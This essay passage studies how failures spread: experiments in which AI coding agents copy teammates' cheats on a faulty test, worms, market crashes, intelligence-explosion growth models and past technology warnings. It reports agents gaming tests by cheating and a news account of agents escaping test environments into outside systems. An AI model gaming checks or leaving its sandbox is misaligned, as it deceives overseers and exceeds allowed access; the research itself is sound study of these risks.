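| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In the last row, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. A rejected cheat still showed them how to pass the test. Catching a fault did not lower k to zero while other agents could still read it.

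Vaid then arranged agents in networks of 256 to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled work from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, growing by a factor of about 1.4 per round.

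Some of this cheating started without contagion. In a network with 191 ordinary agents, 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheats must have started without it. Seeing honest agents fail may have prompted them. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, though they had seen no one cheat. The growth per round is therefore only a rough guide to k.

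On another problem, none of 3,055 agent submissions broke the rule, even though the model and the kind of network were the same. An operator who had tested only this problem would have seen no sign that rule-breaking could grow rapidly on the other.

The experiment ended after a few rounds, so it doesn't show where the cheating would have stopped, but warnings slowed it. When honest agents posted warnings in the networks, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, one cheater with no label led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. Late warnings were much less effective, and 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record already labelled a cheat as accepted.

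Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid is cautious about this result because another group had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results are therefore good evidence that cheating can spread between agents, but much weaker evidence of how often it does in ordinary use.

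Events outside the laboratory are harder to judge. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached outside systems. An escape starts a chain reaction only if it leads to further escapes, and a report that an agent got out is not enough to tell whether others would have followed. The European Commission was still planning its formal investigations at the time, so official findings on what stopped the agents may take a while.

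### What the brakes had in common

Perrow's theory of normal accidents and its rival, high-reliability theory, each explain part of this record. Knight's loss began much as Perrow would expect, with a missed server, a reused switch and an untested change made seven years earlier, none of which would have done much harm alone. The 1979 alarm came from a training tool, which fits the suspicion that safety measures create new ways to fail. But neglect also played a part, as high-reliability theorists would predict. Patches for the flaws that Code Red and Slammer exploited were available before the worms spread, and Knight ignored 97 e-mails.

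Which theory better explains how the failures ended depends on their speed. Trained people did well against false missile warnings, when they had some minutes and a second source of evidence, and against the Morris worm, when they had two days. They did nothing useful about Slammer until it was nearly over. The flash crash reversed at a pause that designers had built in, the kind of stop Perrow's theory would lead us to expect in a tightly coupled system. A high-reliability theorist could fairly reply that somebody at the exchange had to foresee a cascade and install the pause.

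| Case | What multiplied | How fast | What stopped it | Kind of brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Copies of a program | Up to 6,000 machines within hours | University staff who shared fixes | Human |
| Code Red, 2001 | Copies of a program | Doubled every 37 minutes | A date its author had set | Mostly luck |
| Slammer, 2003 | Copies of a program | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Full networks, then a lack of targets | Natural |
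| Flash crash, 2010 | Sales of futures | A few minutes | A five-second trading pause | Designed |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Repeated orders | Nearly 1,500 trades a second | Staff, after 45 minutes | Human, and late |
| Missile warnings, 1979–83 | Nothing, though launches could have | Minutes to decide | Officers who checked other evidence | Human, with designed backups |
| Agent experiment, 2026 | Cheating | About 1.4 times a round | The experiment ended, and warnings slowed it | Partial |

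One way to read the table is that something has always stopped these failures in time. None of them did lasting damage on a large scale, even though nobody had prepared for most of them. People also learned from them. After the Morris worm, for instance, American agencies set up emergency response centres for computer security.

But "held" overstates what happened with Slammer, which infected nearly every machine it could. The damage was modest because of what the worm's author chose to put in it. The same is true to some extent of Code Red and the Morris worm.

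The other reading, which fits the details better, is that whatever stopped these failures depended on slowness, human judgement and machines that did not adapt. Each worm had a fixed feature that people could easily use to block it, such as a file name, a numerical address or a channel that little else used. AI agents may be harder to block this way. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a filter looking for copies of the original cheat would have missed them. But the AI reviewer read the code and caught almost all of the cheats it saw, so adaptable machines can also help the defence.

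People can add a delay to a process that has none, as the Chicago exchange did when it paused trading, so the next failure won't necessarily spread unchecked. But the exchange could pause the whole market because it owned it. Slammer crossed a network with no single owner, and each administrator could switch off only their own machines.

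## Would machine self-improvement sustain itself?

Every copy of Slammer was identical, so the worm never got better at spreading and soon ran out of targets. In an intelligence explosion, each machine would be better at designing machines than the one before it, so k might rise over time. Whether it would depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

### From von Neumann to Good

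In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann discussed machines that build other machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his argument that there is a critical level of complexity. Below it, a machine can build only machines simpler than itself, as a lathe makes simpler parts. Above it, a machine can build others at least as complex as itself, and the process can become "explosive". Evolution suggests that he was right about what is possible above this level, since single cells eventually had descendants as complex as whales. But that took more than a billion years, so the process can still be very slow.

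I. J. Good thought it would be fast. He wrote in 1959 that once a machine is good enough at design, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote his better-known version from 1965, in which "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The argument is roughly this:

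1. People can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. That machine can therefore design one better than itself.
3. So can the new machine, and each one after it.
4. Each gain is large enough to produce the next one at least as quickly.
5. So machine intelligence grows faster and faster, until it is far beyond anything human.

The fourth step is a hidden premise, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better still, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as the first three steps require, but none is ever more than 22% better than the first.

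### A model of the feedback

Economists have a standard way to write down the missing premise. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does on a given set of chips. Then

growth rate of S = c × (research effort) × S^(−b),

where c is a constant and b measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. The returns to software research, r, are 1/b. This is the number of times S doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

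When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, doubling S doubles the research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(1−b), which rises with S when b is below 1 (that is, when r is above 1).

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers need a month and a half, and at that rate each later doubling takes three quarters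 as long as the last. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months, roughly Eth and Davidson's estimate of the pace in early 2025.

| r | First three doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain | When the model diverges |
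|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 27 years | Never |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 20 months | 20.5 months |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. The times add up to 6/(1 − 0.89), or about 55 months, by which point the formula gives infinitely many doublings. This is impossible, because an experiment takes some time to run however clever its designer is, and a program needs some operations to do its job. As software gets close to such limits, r falls towards zero and progress slows, so the formula must stop applying at some point before month 55. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limits should lie just above human ability. They point out, for example, that developers will probably train the first AI able to do all AI research with far more computation than a human brain performs while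 growing up, which leaves a lot of room for greater efficiency.

A chain reaction in worms or markets dies out after a limited number of events when k is below 1, but in this model progress only slows when r is below 1, and it can still be very fast for a while. If AI took over all the research when software was already doubling every month, then at r = 0.7 the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Including the initial one-month doubling, that is roughly a thirtyfold improvement in under a year. People who had to understand and correct such machines, as Wiener wanted, might not find this much easier than an explosion.

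It would also be hard to tell early on whether doublings were getting faster or slower. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about eight months at r = 0.7 and just over five at r = 1.2, and ordinary variation between AI models could easily hide that difference.

### Estimates of r

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The research group Epoch AI has done this for several kinds of software, using the number of researchers to measure effort. Eth and Davidson report Epoch's central estimates.

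| Kind of software | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these, but the estimate for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. They then raise the estimate for two reasons. Improvements made after a model's main training multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. AI also gains new abilities, not just efficiency, which might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. Finally, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power was growing when the historical gains were made, and it would not grow in a software explosion.

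The final range for r includes the threshold of 1. The adjustments are based mostly on judgement, and they are large compared with the distance from the threshold. A reader who accepts the downward adjustment for fixed hardware but not the two upward ones would probably put r below 1.

More recent figures don't narrow this down much. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast AI software efficiency grows, including one of threefold a year for the main stage of training and another of tenfold a year for the whole process. If research effort has grown about as fast as the supply of AI chips, which is 3.3-fold a year, then r is about 0.9 on the slower estimate and 1.9 on the faster one. The calculation is crude because chips are only part of research effort, but the difference between the software estimates alone is enough to move r across the threshold.

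A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates a 60% chance that such an explosion, if it happens, would pack more than three years of progress into less than one year.

### Computing power for experiments

Probably the best objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

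How much it matters depends on how labour and computing power combine. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, computing power may account for about two thirds of research effort and labour for one third. In that case

research effort = (labour)^(1/3) × (computing power)^(2/3),

and doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26%. The effective return falls to a third of r, which puts it below 1 on the figures used there. For progress to accelerate on fixed chips, r itself would have to be above 3. Other analysts give labour a somewhat larger share. With 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, r would have to be above about 1.8.

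Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. They can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could pick better experiments, catch bugs before they start, and stop them once the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts, hardly need chips.

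The first reply would restore the full value of r if experiments of a fixed kind stayed equally useful, because doubling S would then double the number of experiments as well as the number of researchers. But if an idea has to work on something close to the largest model that a company can train, researchers would use each gain in efficiency to test bigger models, and the number of tests would stay the same. It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. One attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power used changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a better method, which is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

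Training time is a related problem. The largest models take months to train, so new generations might not arrive any faster however many ideas there are. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, developers could train a model effectively ten times larger in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. This seems reasonable as long as S keeps improving, but shortening training means giving up some capability in each generation.

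### Harder ideas and unautomated tasks

Another common objection is that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. This is true, but it shows only that b is above zero, and an explosion requires b to be below 1. Each improvement in computer chips has taken more work than the last, yet Davidson estimated r for computing hardware at about 7 over its history, which may be too high. Chip progress hasn't exploded because people do much of the research and their numbers grow slowly.

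A better version of the objection is that as chips became more plentiful, researchers could look for methods that only worked at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ideas. With a fixed number of chips there would be no new scale, so b might be higher than any historical estimate.

The other worry is that AI might do most research tasks but not all. If people still have to do tasks that took up 10% of the original time, research can't go more than ten times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a system has two parts that each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole system about 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the whole system more than twice as efficient. They expect this to produce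 "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls at whatever AI can't yet improve.

Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by starting their analysis at the point where AI can do every task in AI research. The objection is then about whether and when AI will reach that point.

Judging which research is worth doing was one of AI's weaker areas in 2026. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5, the best-known model reported, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The agents matched people on broad directions but fell far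 behind on concrete approaches.

Both tests count agreement with people as success, so an AI with better judgement than people could also do badly on them. That is unlikely to explain the results, though, because the models' other research skills were still uneven. The tests are fair evidence that some tasks were hard to automate in 2026, but they provide no evidence that those tasks will stay that way.

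### What the evidence of 2026 measures

Cunningham and colleagues split the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors. Progress accelerates without any growth in chips or staff if

r × (rise in research effort as AI gets more capable) × (rise in capability as software gets more efficient) > 1,

where each rise is a percentage change divided by the percentage change that causes it. The formula is useful for sorting the evidence, because a result can be striking and still concern only one factor.

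They then estimate whether self-improvement was sustaining itself in September 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggested a gain of about 9%. Self-improvement was therefore probably not yet sustaining itself, but the 9% figure was rising, and both numbers are so rough that the gap between them is not very reassuring.

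The most relevant experiment is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model described its experiments to a separate coding agent instead of writing code itself. The agent was the same for all participants and ran the work on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

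A model that reaches the expert's score in half the chip time has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This bears on the computing bottleneck, because an AI that picks better experiments gets more out of the same chips, as Eth and Davidson had suggested it might. It shows how fast research effort rises as AI gets more capable, but provides little evidence about how much effort the next software improvement will need, so it isn't a measurement of r.

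The models' final scores showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months throughout, although newer models reached good answers much sooner. Real research often has no clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance.

None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to invent anything, or the problems may not have required new ideas.

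Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the model of Cunningham and colleagues and found that progress could sustain itself over most of the plausible range, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation, which seems right. It also assumes that, as AI gets more capable, its multiplier grows as fast in real frontier research as it did on their eight small problems, and that the original model had not already counted this effect.

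METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the report. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the main estimate was about twice Anthropic's historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

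They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Several of their methods extend recent trends without assuming that AI speeds up research, and give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. Those dates don't depend on r, which mainly affects what happens afterwards. A company with r = 0.5 could become 1.7 times as fast when it first got useful AI researchers, then slow down as the easier ideas ran out.

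The speed-up may also come partly from extra computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more computing power. Counting this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If Anthropic had three times as much research computing power as it would otherwise have had, then with an exponent of 0.45, the extra chips alone would make progress 1.6 times as fast, leaving a factor of only 1.2 for everything else. The source of the speed-up matters because a software explosion has to keep going on a fixed number of chips.

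*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines a sharper change at OpenAI, using the company's figures for how well its models predict text after the first and largest stage of training. On a logarithmic scale, the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This is strong evidence of faster progress, but it doesn't look much like the feedback in the growth model. At r = 1.2, growth speeds up by only 12% with each doubling of S, so a sevenfold increase would take about 17 doublings. A sudden break is more likely to come from a new method, many more chips, or a jump in the share of research that AI does.

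Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that prediction error leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A model can therefore become much more capable without its prediction error changing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Better software must therefore account for much of their improvement.

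That gives us some information about the growth of S, one of the two quantities needed to estimate r. The other is research effort, which can be large even when the final training run is modest, because a huge number of experiments can come first. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

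Outsiders would need both halves from the same company over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much research money goes into running AI models as researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing power. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, but r depends on growth rates, so a single snapshot is not enough to estimate it.

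## How past warnings about technology have turned out

AI companies have published too little for outsiders to tell whether self-improvement would sustain itself, so people often argue from history instead. They point out that earlier generations were also warned that some new technology would ruin them, and the world survived. Whether that is reassuring depends on what happened to the dangers those warnings described.

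A warning can turn out in four ways. It may come true, like Alexander Fleming's warning in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin might breed resistant microbes. People may avert the danger, as governments have largely done by phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The warning may be a false alarm. Or it may still be untested because the conditions for the danger haven't arisen yet.

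An averted danger can be hard to tell from a false alarm, because in both cases someone gave a warning and no disaster followed. Comparing people who were protected with people who weren't occasionally helps. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate everyone against swine flu but reached only about 40 million of 200 million people, according to *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013). No epidemic broke out among the other 160 million either, so the vaccine can't have been what prevented one. The computer faults of the year 2000 are harder to judge, because programmers repaired much of the important software beforehand.

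### Two searches for useful foresight

Two organisations concerned about AI have searched history for people who prepared for a danger long before it arrived. The first was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked researcher Jonah Sinick to study past attempts to plan decades ahead. They promised in advance to publish their whole email exchange, which made it harder to leave out awkward findings. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) summarises the first few cases and draws no confident conclusions.

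One case was the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who worked out more than a century ago how carbon dioxide warms the Earth. Scientists still use his equation, which in modern notation is roughly

warming = s × log₂(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the new one and s is the warming from one doubling. Each doubling adds the same amount of warming, so going from 280 to 560 parts per million has the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120.

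Arrhenius was right that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, but he was badly wrong about how quickly people would burn them, and he expected the warming to do people good. MIRI points out that if people had taken him seriously and burned more fuel to help humanity, they would probably have done harm. Someone can be right about how a process works and still give bad advice about it.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of population and resources, has a reputation as a failed prophecy. Sinick shared this view at first, and noted that the oldest of its authors was 31 and that none had a record in long-range forecasting. He changed his mind after reading the book along with its critics and defenders. Its main claim is that society will probably collapse by 2100 if resource use keeps growing exponentially. That date is more than 70 years away, so the warning is still untested. The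 claim is also hard to refute, because it could still be true if growth slowed and society did not collapse. One reader of MIRI's summary suggested that such an influential book might have helped prevent the collapse it described.

The research group AI Impacts ran a broader and quicker search. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers 20 leads, from the Swiss army's mountain fortresses to a fungus that kills banana plants. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. A high score meant that the effort resembled work on AI risk, because people had acted early, on a complex prediction about a new and severe threat, with little feedback on whether they were succeeding. How many years ahead people had acted counted for 20 of the 44 points of weight, lack of feedback for 10, complexity for 5, novelty for 3, and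 the other three criteria for 2 each.

Korzekwa could not find enough information to score one lead. The other 19 averaged 5.6. For comparison, he gave 7.24 to the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep nuclear weapons from Germany. The highest-scoring lead was antibiotic resistance at 7.11, and the lowest was the supposed "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union at 3.22.

These scores do not measure whether a warning was right. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book about overpopulation, scored 5.99, although AI Impacts describes Ehrlich's predictions as inaccurate. The year 2000 problem scored 5.76. The scores are also very rough. Korzekwa's high estimates were on average 80% above his low ones, and more than half of the leads had a high estimate above Szilárd's score.

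Half an hour is also too short to catch some errors. AI Impacts says Fleming gave his warning more than 20 years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria, but doctors were already reporting resistant staphylococci in the 1940s. On the survey's scale, cutting a lead time from 20 years to none lowers the total score by about 3.1 points. If Korzekwa used the longer lead time, his most promising case belongs near the bottom of the list. Sinick's change of mind about *The Limits to Growth* is another reason to distrust quick verdicts.

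The survey's most interesting result is that even people preparing for rare events usually had some feedback to learn from. On a scale where 10 means no feedback, the leads averaged 3.8 and none scored above 7. New Orleans had earlier hurricanes to study before Katrina, and the Swiss could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common enough that people working on AI should expect some too, or that AI may be a rare exception because people get only one attempt at controlling it. The first reading holds for ordinary faults, since developers now see AI agents fail every day. But they learn less from those failures about what a machine would do once nobody could stop it.

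### Szilárd's warning

Szilárd thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that neutrons could split uranium. He saw what it might mean for weapons and told almost nobody. Sinick set the case aside in 2013 because he thought the danger was so obvious that predicting it was not impressive. MIRI later commissioned a 72-page study from Katja Grace. According to MIRI's *New report*, the study found that Szilárd correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the war with Germany.

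His attempts to act on these predictions were less successful. He patented the chain reaction secretly in 1934. Grace could not tell whether he meant to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and found that the patent did neither. After news of uranium fission became public in January 1939, Szilárd wanted to persuade other physicists to keep quiet but was held up by a bad cold. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that three of these physicists independently had the idea of a chain reaction within about a week. One was Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who refused to suppress his results. In April he published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

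Grace thinks Szilárd's secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but the project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. His letter with Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt led to a committee that, according to Ord, left the American programme short of resources for years. Szilárd's warning was about as accurate as a warning can be, but it made rather little difference. One laboratory's refusal was enough to undo his work with the others, which is the weakness von Neumann saw in bans on dangerous technology.

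### Scoring Wiener

Wiener made enough claims about automation to have a small track record of his own.

| Claim | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Learning machines can surprise and beat their programmers | Came true in his lifetime |
| Machines will play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years | Came true after about 23 |
| Automation will cause a depression worse than that of the 1930s | Has not happened, but he set no date |
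| A war machine trained on games could win on points and destroy its own country | Untested |

In 1960 Wiener attributed the chess forecast to friends working on the problem and declined to make one himself because he was no chess expert. An annotation on an online copy of his paper dates the achievement to about 23 years later, which fits the chess computer Belle, rated a master in 1983. The forecast was good, though a range of 15 years is easier to hit than a single date. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell did worse. They predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997.

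Wiener's forecast about jobs is harder to judge. He wrote that automation would devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions", until an average person had nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. He said the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He tried to warn American union leaders but could not convince them that the threat was serious.

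Sinick (2013), in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, called Wiener's predictions of unemployment naive, at least in hindsight. American unemployment was around 6% when Wiener was writing and around 7% in later decades, compared with about 20% in the Depression. Sinick thought Wiener had relied on a single argument, that employers will dismiss people whose work machines can do, and had overlooked what happens next. He borrowed an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten of each. If automation halves the labour in a hot dog, some workers can move to making buns, and the same 30 units make 15 of each without leaving anyone out of work.

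This assumes that people are still needed for the buns. If machines can make both parts for less than it costs to keep a worker alive, the workers have no other job to move to. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued in the comments that Wiener had such machines in mind. Wiener's claim about the average person depended on "taking the second revolution as accomplished", and Dai could not find a date for when that would happen. Sinick replied that Wiener's approach to the unions suggested he thought the problem was urgent, but Dai answered that this approach amounted to a few letters.

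American figures from late 2026 don't settle the matter either. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, far below the rates of the 1930s, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). But Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers blamed a lack of hiring and named AI as a possible cause. Wiener was wrong if he meant the decades after 1950, but if he meant the time when machines can do most routine mental work, the evidence is only now starting to come in.

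Sinick's criticism of Wiener's methods did not hold up as well as his economics. MIRI's summary repeated Sinick's impression that Wiener hadn't changed his views much as evidence came in. When Dai asked what evidence he meant, Sinick answered that he had given no justification at the time, no longer remembered his reasons and might not have had good ones. He guessed that the remark came mainly from "a general strong prior" that people don't seek out and try to understand other people's opinions. He added that checking every statement in such a long exchange would have taken far too long.

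Dai also argued that Wiener may have changed his mind, because he no longer mentioned unemployment in his 1960 paper. But Wiener returned to the subject a few years later in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc*, where he wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer a matter of conjecture. Sinick may therefore have been right that Wiener kept his view, but Sinick had not shown it. As the exchange illustrates, researchers doing studies like this can easily conclude that forecasters were stubborn if they already expect it.

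### Grey goo

The closest precedent for a runaway chain reaction among machines is "grey goo", the fear that tiny robots could copy themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things atom by atom. He imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, with each copy doing the same. Here k is 2, so after 36 generations, or ten hours, there would be about 69 billion machines. On the website of the Foresight Institute, which he founded, Drexler warns that artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

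The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the idea to a much larger audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines can copy themselves, which makes them dangerous in a way that nuclear weapons are not. He proposed that people give up research into the most dangerous kinds of knowledge.

Four years later Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a revised view, which Drexler summarises in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). They argued that factories the size of a desktop printer could make products from tiny parts more simply and efficiently than swarms of self-copying machines could, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator needs. Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and said the main danger was what people would deliberately do with the technology, but he noted that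 no physical law forbids the scenario.

Nobody has built the self-replicating machines that grey goo would require, so the danger is better described as untested than as a false alarm. It became less likely because the dangerous design turned out not to be the useful one. The same is mostly not true of AI. Software costs almost nothing to copy, companies profit from agents that act without approval, and several companies want machines that improve machines. Applying Drexler's revised argument to AI would require showing that tools without these features do the job better.

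The episode also shows that a vivid warning can distort a debate. Drexler had described the worst case so that people would weigh the risks of nanotechnology along with its benefits. He later complained that the image of swarming robots had dominated the discussion instead, and that researchers who wanted to distance their work from it had denied scientifically sound ideas. He still thought leaving out the risks would have been irresponsible, but he wished he had given the scenario a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

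### How many alarms were false?

Hansen and Tickner wrote their study for a European Environment Agency report on warnings that governments had ignored. For the agency's previous report, in 2001, the editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. This time Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real.

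Only four of the 88 passed:

- **Swine flu**: the vaccination campaign of 1976.
- **Saccharin**: a 1977 American rule that required a warning label on the sweetener, which officials believed could cause cancer in people.
- **Corn blight**: a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.
- **Food irradiation**: American regulators' reluctance to allow a treatment that kills germs in food.

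In about a third of the cases, the risk was real. For example, a ten-year American research programme found that acid rain, which critics had dismissed, harmed spruce and fir forests at high altitude. In another third, including mobile phones, Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence was still unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, or the critics had considered only one of several risks, or a rule against one danger might have created another.

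The result depends heavily on the definition. The false fear that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The Scientific Alliance, a British group that opposes heavy use of precaution, complained in an article for Cambridge Network that fears campaigners are still spreading can't count until a government gives in to them. This is a fair criticism. The group also says the chapter treats the MMR question as unsettled, but the chapter classes the fear as an alarm without regulation and reports that large studies found no link.

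Proving that something is harmless is also very hard. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. A strict standard of proof will therefore leave many false alarms classed as unsettled.

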